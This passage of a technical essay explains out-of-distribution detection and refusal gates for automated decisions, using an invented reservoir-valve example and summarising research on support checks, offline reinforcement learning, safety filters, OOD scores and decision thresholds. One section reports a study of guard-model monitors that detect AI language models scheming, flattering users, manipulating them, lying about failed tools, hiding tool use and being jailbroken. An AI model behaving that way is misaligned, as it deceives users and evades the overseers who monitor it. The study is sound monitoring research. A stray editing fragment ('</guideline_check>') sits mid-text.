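for every such action. Oberst and colleagues use the common rule of thumb *ε* = 0.1. A probability just above zero would not be enough, because the usual way to judge a new policy from old records is to weight each outcome by 1/*p*(*a*|*x*), which compensates for how rarely people took the action. At a probability of 0.1, one record counts ten times. At 0.01 it counts a hundred times, and a single odd night could settle the result.

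Suppose that 14 mm of rain an hour falls on wet soil one November night. The records cover this weather, with 60 hours of heavy rain, most of them on wet soil, but the valve was never more than half open during those hours. The table divides the 60 hours by valve setting, again with invented numbers.

| Valve setting | Hours | Share | Support check (*ε* = 0.1) | Normative gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
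| 5–10% | 2 | 3% | Refuses | Allows |
| 10–20% | 9 | 15% | Passes | Allows |
| 20–30% | 21 | 35% | Passes | Allows |
| 30–40% | 19 | 32% | Passes | Allows |
| 40–50% | 9 | 15% | Passes | Engineer approves |
| Above 50% | 0 | 0% | Refuses | Engineer approves |

In heavy rain, the software may act alone only at settings between 10% and 40%. It should discard unsupported settings before comparing forecasts, because the forecast for such a setting may be badly wrong and still look the best.

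An engineer decides on any valve opening above 50%, but the support check is still useful to her. The predictor returns a number for any setting, and its forecast for a 70% opening looks just like its forecast for 30%. For a 70% opening in heavy rain, it extrapolates from narrower openings or lighter rain. An engineer who knows this can ignore the forecast and calculate the flow from the valve size and water depth.

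The shares depend on how the company divides the settings into bands. Almost every setting would fail if the bands were one percentage point wide, and every setting would pass if a single band ran from 0% to 100%. The company has to decide how far apart two settings can be before experience with one is little use for judging the other. It should count storms as well as hours, because hours from the same storm resemble each other and all nine hours between 40% and 50% might come from one storm.

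Overlap also helps only if the records include whatever guided the engineers' choices. Suppose they opened the valve to 45% only after a farmer upstream phoned to say the rain was easing, and nobody recorded the call. The water would then have risen less partly because of the weather, but the predictor would attribute the whole effect to the valve. The support check would still pass the setting because the records include hours at that setting.

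### Turning the covered region into readable rules

A table can show what the company's records cover for one kind of weather and one valve, but with 150 inputs the company would need another method. Oberst and colleagues developed one, OverRule, which describes the covered region in short rules that a specialist can read and criticise.

The method first scatters random points evenly over all possible input values. It then searches for a short rule that includes nearly all the real records and as few of the random points as possible. Within the region this rule defines, it estimates the probability of each action and marks the records where every relevant probability is at least *ε*. It then looks for a second short rule that separates the marked records from the rest, and a case must satisfy both rules.

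The first rule is necessary because a model of the probabilities produces an estimate even where there are no records. Oberst and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of iris flowers. They applied an earlier method, which lacks such a rule, to find the region shared by two species, and the resulting region included several flowers of a third species that was absent from the method's data.

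The antibiotic test used records of 64,593 patients with urinary tract infections at two American medical centres. Oberst and colleagues wanted to identify the patients for whom these records could be used to evaluate a published prescribing guideline. Their version of the guideline recommends one of two standard drugs, excluding any that the patient recently took or the infection recently resisted, with a third drug as the fallback. The records can show how well the guideline works only for patients whose doctors had a reasonable chance of prescribing the drug it recommends.

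With a minimum probability of 0.1, the rules covered about 42,000 patients, or 64%. Oberst and colleagues also identified about 14,000 patients who clearly qualified under the guideline, and the rules included 96% of them. An infectious-disease specialist found that the rules mostly made clinical sense. One rule described ordinary female outpatients, and another excluded intensive-care patients, whose infections tend to be more complicated. The specialist found a few exclusions harder to explain, such as congestive heart failure, which can be mild or severe.

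This is good evidence that the rules describe where doctors followed the guideline. It does not test whether predictions for the covered patients would be accurate, because the comparison is with a hand-picked group and a specialist's opinion.

OverRule can also miss a gap. In another test, Oberst and colleagues deleted every man with an irregular heartbeat, about 5% of the patients, from a sample of the same records. With their recommended settings, the final rules described this gap in 62% of runs. Many of the other rules described pairs of rare features, such as two uncommon drugs that no patient had taken together. Even when a list of rules is short enough to check easily for mistakes, a reader cannot easily notice what is missing from it.

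### Predicting what a series of actions will do

The records may cover an opening made at six in the evening but not the reservoir level it produces by midnight. Software that plans several steps ahead therefore needs support for the whole path. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for software that learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, entirely from past records.

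Their method first learns a model of how each action changes the state of the system. It then sorts every pair of a state *s* and an action *a* with an "unknown state-action detector". A pair is known only if one can guarantee that

*D*(*P̂*(·|*s*, *a*), *P*(·|*s*, *a*)) ≤ *α*.

Here *P̂* is the learned distribution of next states, *P* is the true one, and *D* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. Every other pair is unknown, even if the model happens to be right about it. Larger datasets can enlarge the known region, and so can inputs that reflect the physics of the problem.

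Next, the method builds a pessimistic copy of the learned model. In this copy, known pairs lead where the model predicts, but unknown pairs lead to an artificial state called HALT, which the system can never leave and where it incurs a penalty at every step. The software then searches for the best policy in this copy. The search avoids plans that look good only because the model is wrong about untried actions, since those plans now end in HALT.

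Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic copy can exceed its real value by at most

2*γR*<sub>max</sub>*α*/(1 − *γ*)²,

plus a term for errors about the starting state. *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward in one step, and *γ* is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The tolerance *α* has to be very small for this to mean much. With *R*<sub>max</sub> = 1 and *γ* = 0.99, all values lie between −100 and 100. An *α* of 0.01 then allows an excess of 198, which is nearly the whole scale, while an *α* of 0.0001 allows about 2.

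In practice *P* is unknown, so nobody can calculate *D*. Kidambi and colleagues instead train four neural networks on the same records, each with different starting weights and the data in a different order. The researchers then measure the largest distance between any two of the four predictions and call the pair unknown if it exceeds a threshold. For a 30% opening, four such networks might forecast water levels of 212, 214, 211 and 215 cm below the top of the dam, which gives a largest gap of 4 cm. For a 70% opening, they might forecast 240, 197, 276 and 223 cm, a gap of 79 cm. With a threshold of 20 cm, the detector accepts the 30% opening and sends the 70% opening to HALT.

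The proof does not cover this substitute. Four networks can agree and all be wrong, and networks whose predictions barely change with the valve setting would agree at every setting.

The method nevertheless did well when Kidambi and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots that hop, walk or run, with five sets of records for each. It achieved the highest average score in 12 of the 20 combinations, and the next best method did so in 5. Without the pessimistic copy, the same approach matched some earlier methods at first, but on three of the robots its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement because the search was exploiting errors in the model.

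Pessimism cannot make up for experience missing from the records. The method scored 3,663 on the four-legged robot when the records came from a partly trained controller, but only 1,001 when they came from random movements. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from records can avoid such a loss if the best policy needs actions the records lack.

### Treating an unsupported prediction as a failure

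MOReL uses its detector while the software is learning a policy. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that runs while a robot is working and can replace its actions. A learned model compresses the robot's camera images into a short numerical description of the scene and predicts how each action will change that description.

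A demonstration with a simulated car shows why the filter must check the action as well as the predicted result. The model's training data had no examples of the car entering a forbidden zone. When the planned actions led there, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside. That predicted scene resembled the training data, so checking it alone would not have revealed the error.

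Seo and colleagues measure how much several models disagree when predicting the next scene from the current one. Their measure, *u*, is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the models' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all the models predict the same wide range of outcomes because the process is noisy, the two terms cancel and *u* is zero. If each model predicts a narrow range of outcomes but the ranges differ, *u* is large. Their filter compares *u* with a threshold *ε*, which they set by conformal calibration on held-out familiar runs.

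The safety margin of a scene *z* is then

*m*(*z*, *u*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)}.

The first term is negative in a scene that the model classifies as a failure, such as a toppled block. The second is negative when the disagreement exceeds the threshold, and *κ* is a positive scaling factor. The filter therefore treats an unsupported prediction the same way as a visible failure. It also looks ahead by calculating the lowest margin that the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from that point on. If a proposed action would bring this value to about zero or below, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

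In one test, the car had to avoid a zone that none of the 1,000 training runs had entered. The filter correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. A version that checked only the familiarity of the scene recognised 56% of the unsafe states.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

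| Version | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unsupported predictions also count as failures | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, but noise also raises the disagreement measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Counting unsupported predictions as failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but led to many more interventions. The last version had slightly fewer failures than that, mainly because the robot often did not finish. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 sequences of movements that had made a real robot knock over a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with the full filter than with the one for known failures.

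A failure rate of 20% would be far too high for a dam. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter offers no guarantee about the system as a whole and that the model can be wrong even about familiar steps. Unlike the water company's table of water levels, the filter's replacement actions come from the same learned model as its warnings.

### Where disagreement stops being informative

Both methods rely on models disagreeing more where they are more wrong. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this on DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict the results of actions. Disagreement ranked prediction errors well only near the training data and got worse at it farther away, so it is least reliable in the region that a support check is supposed to detect.

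Vakalis added a measure of support to the disagreement score, fixed the combined score in advance, and tested it on new groups of cases. In both comparisons, the combined score ranked errors worse than disagreement alone, which remained informative. This result concerns the ranking of errors, whereas a gate only has to refuse cases that are far from the data. It seems safer to refuse those cases with a distance check alone, then use disagreement on the cases that remain.

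Even in situations close to its training data, a model can be wrong about what an action does. Vakalis tested three versions of another model on a simulated running robot, in situations that arise during normal running. All three represented the robot's current speed reasonably well. But when Vakalis varied the robot's movements slightly, the three versions' predictions of how its speed would change five steps later were worse than a prediction of no change. The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones and mostly unrelated to them. Five versions of a different model did not fail this badly, but the company should still compare the predicted and actual effects of moving the valve, even at settings that the records cover well.

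### Asking when nothing similar has happened

A refusal can also add to the software's data if the software stores the engineer's answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent that learns this way can avoid irreparable mistakes. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action or at least what the mentor would do. Each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, which the agent never observes.

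The aim is to keep the product of the payoffs high, because the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe every night. If that probability is 0.999 for each night, the average nightly risk is only 0.1%, but the probability of getting through 1,000 nights is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The agent can do without an answer for every input only if answers carry over between similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. Let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* for input *x*, and let *π*(*x*) be the mentor's action. For some constant *L*, and for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

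|*μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × the distance between *x* and *x*′.

If *L* is 0.01 and the nearest night on which the agent asked is 0.2 units away, reusing that night's answer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. The assumption is weakest near thresholds, where a small change in the input can change which actions are safe. If two water levels are a few centimetres apart but the top of the dam lies between them, the right action for one could be disastrous for the other.

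Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent whose questions to its mentor become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid it. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the inputs must also be spread out, so that an adversary cannot concentrate them on a few difficult points. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works under these conditions. As the number of steps grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks a question and the total gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe approach zero.

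This supports the general idea of asking when a case is unlike earlier ones. It does not give the company the number of nights required or the maximum distance allowed between two nights. The algorithm does not require *L*, but a designer would need it to convert a distance into a risk for a particular night.

The guarantee is also relative to a mentor whose action depends only on the input. An engineer who had heard of a wildfire upstream would open the valve earlier than she did last year on a night with the same readings. The software would find last year's answer at a distance of zero, so it would not ask her.

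## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The mean distance to the nearest records and the disagreement between several models can both serve as OOD scores. But most of the research is on scores computed from the inner workings of a single classifier, usually an image classifier.

The reservoir predictor forecasts a water level, not a category. To try these scores, suppose the company also trains a neural network to sort tomorrow's level into three bands: low, safe and high. The network turns the readings into a list of intermediate numbers, the features *h*(*x*). From these it calculates a raw score for each band *c*, the logit *f*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*), and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

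*p*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*) = exp(*f*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*)) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*)).

### Four scores and how they mislead

In each formula below, a higher value means a less familiar input.

| Score | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 1 − max<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*) | A classifier's probabilities |
| Energy | −*T* log Σ<sub>*c*</sub> exp(*f*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*)/*T*) | A classifier's logits and a positive constant *T*, here 1 |
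| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min<sub>*c*</sub> (*h*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>) | The training examples' features, to calculate the class averages *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> and the covariance matrix *V* |
| Negative log-likelihood | −log *q*(*x*) | A separate model *q* of how densely inputs occur |

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed scoring inputs by their maximum class probability in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). This takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already calculates the probabilities. But they warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own, since classifiers often assign high probabilities when they are wrong or the input is unfamiliar.

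One reason is that the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If the logits for the three bands are 11, 3 and 2, the largest probability is 0.9995. If they are 7, −1 and −2, it is still 0.9995, although the evidence for every band is weaker. The energy score does reflect this change, rising from about −11 to about −7. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows almost the same pattern in two real images. The largest class probability was 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

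Energy scores identify unfamiliar inputs to the extent that training lowers energy on familiar data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this lowering as an effect of the usual training method for classifiers. But an unfamiliar input that strongly resembles a known class also has low energy.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, adjusting for each feature's spread and for correlations between features. When the input consists of only a few readings, the company can apply the formula to them directly. Suppose rainfall and soil moisture have a correlation of 0.6. If both are two standard deviations above average one night, the squared distance is 5. If rainfall is two standard deviations above average and soil moisture two below, the squared distance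 is 20, because heavy rain on dry soil goes against the usual pattern. Checking the range of each reading separately would treat the two nights alike. The score can mislead when the features omit whatever makes the input unusual, or when a class does not form a single rounded cluster around its average.

A density model estimates how common an input is without reference to any classes, which seems the most direct way to score unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier studies that such models can rate foreign data as more likely than their training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attributes such errors to likelihood being sensitive to low-level statistics of the input.

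Another cause is that the densest point need not be a typical one. Suppose a model covers 100 hourly weather readings, each varying independently around its average in a bell curve. The record with the highest density has all 100 readings equal to their averages. Real weather practically never produces that record, but a faulty gauge that reports the average every hour would. The Mahalanobis distance also fails on this record, because the record's distance is zero.

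Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If 0.5 mm of rain has a density of 0.10 and 1 mm has a density of 0.06, then 1 mm counts as less familiar. If the company records the natural logarithm of rainfall instead, the densities become 0.05 and 0.06, and 0.5 mm counts as less familiar.

Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. In their simplest example, familiar readings have an average of 0, unfamiliar readings have an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar readings gives −2 and +2 the same density. But the unfamiliar source produces +2 about seven times as often as the familiar source, and −2 about 400 times less often. A model wrongly centred far below zero would rank every higher reading as less familiar, and so separate the two sources better. Knowing which readings to refuse also requires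 the density of the unfamiliar data, which nobody has in advance.

### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers usually compare OOD scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input *x*′ has a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen familiar input *x*, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = *P*(*s*(*x*′) > *s*(*x*)) + ½ *P*(*s*(*x*′) = *s*(*x*)).

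Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Another common measure fixes the detection rate. The tester sets the threshold so that the gate refuses, say, 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, and counts the share of familiar inputs that it also refuses. That share is a false-refusal rate if the predictions for the familiar inputs were good enough. Papers often report FPR@95, but the reader has to check which rate the paper fixes. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and count the unfamiliar ones that the gate also accepts.

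AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed gate uses only one, so none of these figures is a gate's error rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar input and the other 10% below every familiar input. Detector B scores every unfamiliar input above 90% of the familiar inputs and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the company can refuse at most 1% of familiar nights, detector A catches 90% of the unfamiliar nights and detector B catches none.

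AUROC also does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the engineer's workload does. Suppose 10 of the next 10,000 hours are unfamiliar, and the gate refuses 95% of unfamiliar hours and 5% of familiar ones. It will refuse about 500 familiar hours and nine or ten unfamiliar ones, so 98% of the calls to the engineer will be about ordinary weather.

The result also depends on which unfamiliar data the researchers chose. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector that used features from a separate "teacher" model, with classifiers that each covered a single domain of images. Its average FPR@95 was 1.09% when the unfamiliar images came from other domains and 81.21% when they showed new classes from the same domain. For the reservoir, nonsense readings from a sensor might correspond to images from another domain, and a rare kind of storm to a new class within the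 same domain, so a detector that easily catches the nonsense readings may still miss the storm.

Changing the score does not remove this dependence. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that the ranking of detectors changed with the network's features and with how far the unfamiliar images were from the training set. According to *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), most methods for finding unfamiliar objects in images are evaluated by AUROC and FPR@95 pooled over every detection in the benchmark, so a detector could score well overall even if it failed on small or distant objects.

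### A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, so a gate would make mistakes even if its score separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. Guérin and colleagues measured how many by simulating a perfect detector, which refused exactly the test images they knew to be unfamiliar and accepted the rest.

The experiments paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the ordinary images, and three contained images altered to deceive the classifier. Testing each pairing with two neural networks gave 54 tests.

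In most tests with new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. The detector should do best in these tests, because the classifier has no correct label for a new kind of object and refusing one is always justified. In tests with distorted or deceptive images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also refused many correct predictions.

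The 7% figure probably makes the detector look better than it would in ordinary use, because unfamiliar images are much more common in benchmarks. In Guérin and colleagues' brightness example, the classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images, so it makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test adds 10,000 images of new objects, the classifier makes 10,630 errors and the perfect detector lets through only 6% of them. If the test adds only 100 images of new objects, the classifier makes 730 errors and the detector lets through 86%. A company that rarely sees unfamiliar weather should therefore expect most of its forecast errors on nights that look familiar, and it needs another check for those.

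Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input if its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A designer who chose a monitor by its OOD benchmark results could easily have passed over it.

As a simple improvement, they suggest defining what counts as familiar using only the training examples that the predictor gets right. For a basic version of Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of refusals that were justified. The water company could similarly leave out every recorded hour in which the forecast missed by more than its tolerance of 20 cm. Nights like those would then count as unfamiliar, even though the records contain them.

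### The objection that the scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement of a classifier's scores can make them reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns only the features that do so, because its training doesn't require it to distinguish animals from aircraft. If an aeroplane happens to have some of the features that indicate a cat, the classifier may confidently call it a cat.

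On this view, the maximum class probability and the energy score measure the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign, while the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. The designer wanted to know whether the input came from a different source, and these scores don't always indicate that.

Li and colleagues support this with several experiments. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a more general test, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector would have. Even with the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale image data, this classifier's AUROC was more than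 five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set. No score that uses only those features could be expected to separate the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones perfectly.

Scores that use class probabilities or logits misjudged both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many familiar photographs contain several objects, which lowered the network's confidence in any one label, and the scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR@95 of these scores was over 60%, so most unfamiliar images passed at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

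The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks, but it reduced accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. Adding an "anything else" class helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

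This is convincing evidence that a low score does not show that an input is familiar. But some of these failures matter less for a gate than others. In one test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag more than 95% of the examples from another dataset. The task was the same, so the model may well have judged many of those examples correctly, and refusing them would have been a mistake. A network that is unsure between two known labels is also more likely to be wrong, so a gate may have good reason to refuse even a familiar input. The dog that passes as a cat is still a failure for a gate, because the prediction is wrong and the score gives no warning.

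### What an imperfect score can add

An OOD score is worth adding to other checks if it catches some errors that they miss and causes few extra refusals. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guard models, which flag unsafe behaviour in conversations between users and language models.

Commercial guard models have already seen most known kinds of unsafe behaviour, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set of conversations. They then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including extreme flattery, insecure computer code and lies about whether a software tool had worked. They added two OOD scores: the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features, and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of the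 conversation. The combined score was

*S*<sub>combined</sub> = *S*<sub>guard</sub> + *λ S*<sub>OOD</sub>.

They chose the largest weight *λ* that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not tune it on the new failures. Each method flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations each method caught for one of the six base models.

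| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Unsafe conversations of a familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.1% |
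| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The average rose by 7 percentage points, or by 8 for the seven new kinds of failure alone, with no increase in false alarms on familiar conversations. With another family of models, the best combination on a small model did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger without an OOD score. The gain came almost entirely from four of the seven new kinds of failure. On the other three, both versions missed nearly everything. Perplexity helped little there because it is averaged over the whole conversation, so a single false sentence about a tool barely changes it.

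The gain also had a drawback that the 1% figure does not reflect. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 97.8% with both OOD scores added and 98.4% with only the Mahalanobis distance added. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis score reduced its rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average detection of unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

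In its first snowy winter, the water company could likewise let the gate refuse those nights and add them to the familiar data once the forecasts had proved accurate. Adding data needs care because it widens the range of inputs the gate accepts. After 20 harmless conversations in Swahili are added, a harmful one may look more familiar too, so detecting the harm depends more on the guard model.

### When detection is possible in principle

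The failures so far concern particular scores, and a better score might avoid them. Computer scientists have also studied whether any method could succeed. They call detection learnable for a class of situations if an algorithm trained only on familiar data gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as the amount of data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources in the class.

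Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection is not learnable without restrictions on these sources. The main obstacle is overlap between the readings from familiar and unfamiliar nights. Suppose both kinds of night produce certain readings equally often. The gate makes fewer errors by accepting those readings if unfamiliar nights are rare, and by refusing them if unfamiliar nights are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more cannot show whether to accept or refuse.

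Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected neural networks only if the inputs have a finite number of possible values. They also find a more favourable case, in which there are finitely many possible familiar sources and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single rule can come close to the best possible performance both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. They conclude that no detector should be expected to work everywhere.

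text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability means that a number of examples known in advance is enough to reach a given accuracy for any sources in the class. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still reaches that accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the sources and has no general limit.

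They prove that the absence of overlap does not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. Detection is non-uniformly learnable, however, if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance *τ* from every input the familiar source can produce. A gate can then accept any input within *τ* of a training example and refuse the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it refuses fewer familiar ones as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum width, detection is uniformly learnable.

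Other restrictions can replace the gap. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if there is no overlap and the density of either source changes smoothly, with known limits on how fast. It is also non-uniformly learnable if the familiar region is convex, meaning it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points, and the familiar data do not concentrate on its edge. The gate can then accept everything between the training examples. In this convex case, though, no fixed number of examples is enough for every problem, even if the region has a known maximum width.

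These results help explain how detectors can do well on benchmarks despite the impossibility theorems, since many benchmarks use unfamiliar images that differ clearly from the familiar ones. The results are less useful to the water company, because its records contain no unfamiliar nights and so it cannot use them to check that such nights lie at least *τ* away. After a wildfire, a night that needs a refusal can have exactly the same readings as a recorded one.

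### A gate that fired only on the wrong cases

A detector can also fail completely while its calibration results look good. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes such a case in a small language model, with 25.7 million parameters, that answered questions about cause and effect in invented worlds. In some worlds, the target cases, a confounding factor made the correlations misleading, and the model tended to follow them to the wrong answer. Xun built a detector to recognise these worlds and trigger a correction to the model's internal calculations. In the reservoir case, the trigger would cause a refusal instead.

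Xun fixed the thresholds in advance and then tested three versions of the detector on new worlds. No version triggered on any of the 2,400 answers in the target worlds. In ordinary worlds, where the correction was unnecessary, the versions triggered on 6.9% to 7.3% of the answers, above the 2% limit.

Calibration had given little sign of this. According to Xun's detailed account, the detector triggered on none of the ordinary worlds in the validation data and on half of the target worlds, but the abstract reports that it triggered on no unfamiliar worlds during calibration, so the exact result is unclear. Either way, the sample was tiny, because only eight of the 40 calibration worlds were for validation. If the detector triggered on 7% of ordinary worlds, it would still produce no false triggers on eight of them 56% of the time. Nine of the 40 worlds were target cases, so a group of eight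 would include only about two, and a detection rate of one half could mean a single success.

A larger sample of the same kind might not have helped with the new target worlds, because they looked different from the unfamiliar worlds in the calibration set. Xun concludes that the detector had learned to recognise worlds that looked like those in the calibration set rather than worlds that needed correction.

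The other measurements did not reveal the problem either. The model's performance in ordinary worlds hardly changed. In the target worlds, its answers were identical to those it gave without the gated correction, so Xun at first recorded that the correction had been applied without benefit. Only the records of individual answers showed that it had never run. A later experiment applied the correction without the gate, and it helped somewhat but not enough, so a working detector would not have fixed the system.

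The rates come from one small model and an artificial task, so they are weak evidence about other gates. But any organisation that calibrates a detector on a few unfamiliar examples could make the same mistake. If the reservoir's gate refused 7% of ordinary nights and no cloudbursts, the company would see about two refusals a month and might conclude that the gate was working. To find the fault, it would have to check which nights the gate had refused.

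## Setting the thresholds and recording who chose them

Every score needs a threshold. A stricter threshold causes more false refusals but fewer false acceptances, and the company can compare these errors only if it puts them on the same scale.

### What a mistake costs and what a call costs

Let *p* be the probability that tonight's forecast is wrong enough to cause a bad valve setting. Let *L* be the loss from a bad setting, *c* the cost of referring the case to the engineer, and *q* the probability that she then chooses badly herself. If the software acts, the expected loss is *pL*. If it refers the case, the company pays *c* for certain and still faces an expected loss of *qL*. Acting is cheaper when *pL* < *c* + *qL*, and dividing by *L* gives

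*p* < *c*/*L* + *q*.

Suppose waking the engineer costs €100 and a bad setting wastes €5,000 worth of water. If she never chooses badly (*q* = 0), the software may act when *p*, its probability of choosing a bad setting, is below 2%. If she chooses badly in 0.5% of the cases she receives, the limit rises to 2.5%. When *q* = 0, the rule is the version of Chow's rule for character recognition in which a correct answer costs nothing.

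The limit is sensitive to its inputs. When the water is rising fast, *c* should include the harm from waiting, and if that raises *c* to 10, the limit becomes 10%. If a bad setting would flood houses and *L* is 10,000, the limit is 0.02%. The limit also rises with *q*, which is less comfortable. If a company overworks its engineer until she errs in 5% of cases, the limit becomes 7%, so the software may act in more cases because the company has neglected its staff. The arithmetic is correct for that night, but the better response is to hire a second engineer.

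The company cannot observe *p* directly, and neither an OOD score nor the predictor's stated confidence is an estimate of it. It has to estimate *p* by checking how often forecasts failed at each level of the score in held-out records. If 149 independent cases at some level contain no bad forecast, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below 2%. To show that the rate is below 0.02%, it would need about 15,000 such cases, and six years of records contain far fewer independent storms. The company therefore cannot get the evidence for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm, which is a good reason to leave those actions to the engineer under the normative gate.

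The limit also applies to the cases nearest the threshold, where the error rate can be higher than the average. Suppose the gate accepts 1,000 nights and 10 of the forecasts are bad, an average error rate of 1%. If 4 of those 10 fall on the 50 nights closest to the threshold, the error rate on those 50 nights is 8%, and the company should refer them.

### A threshold from ranks

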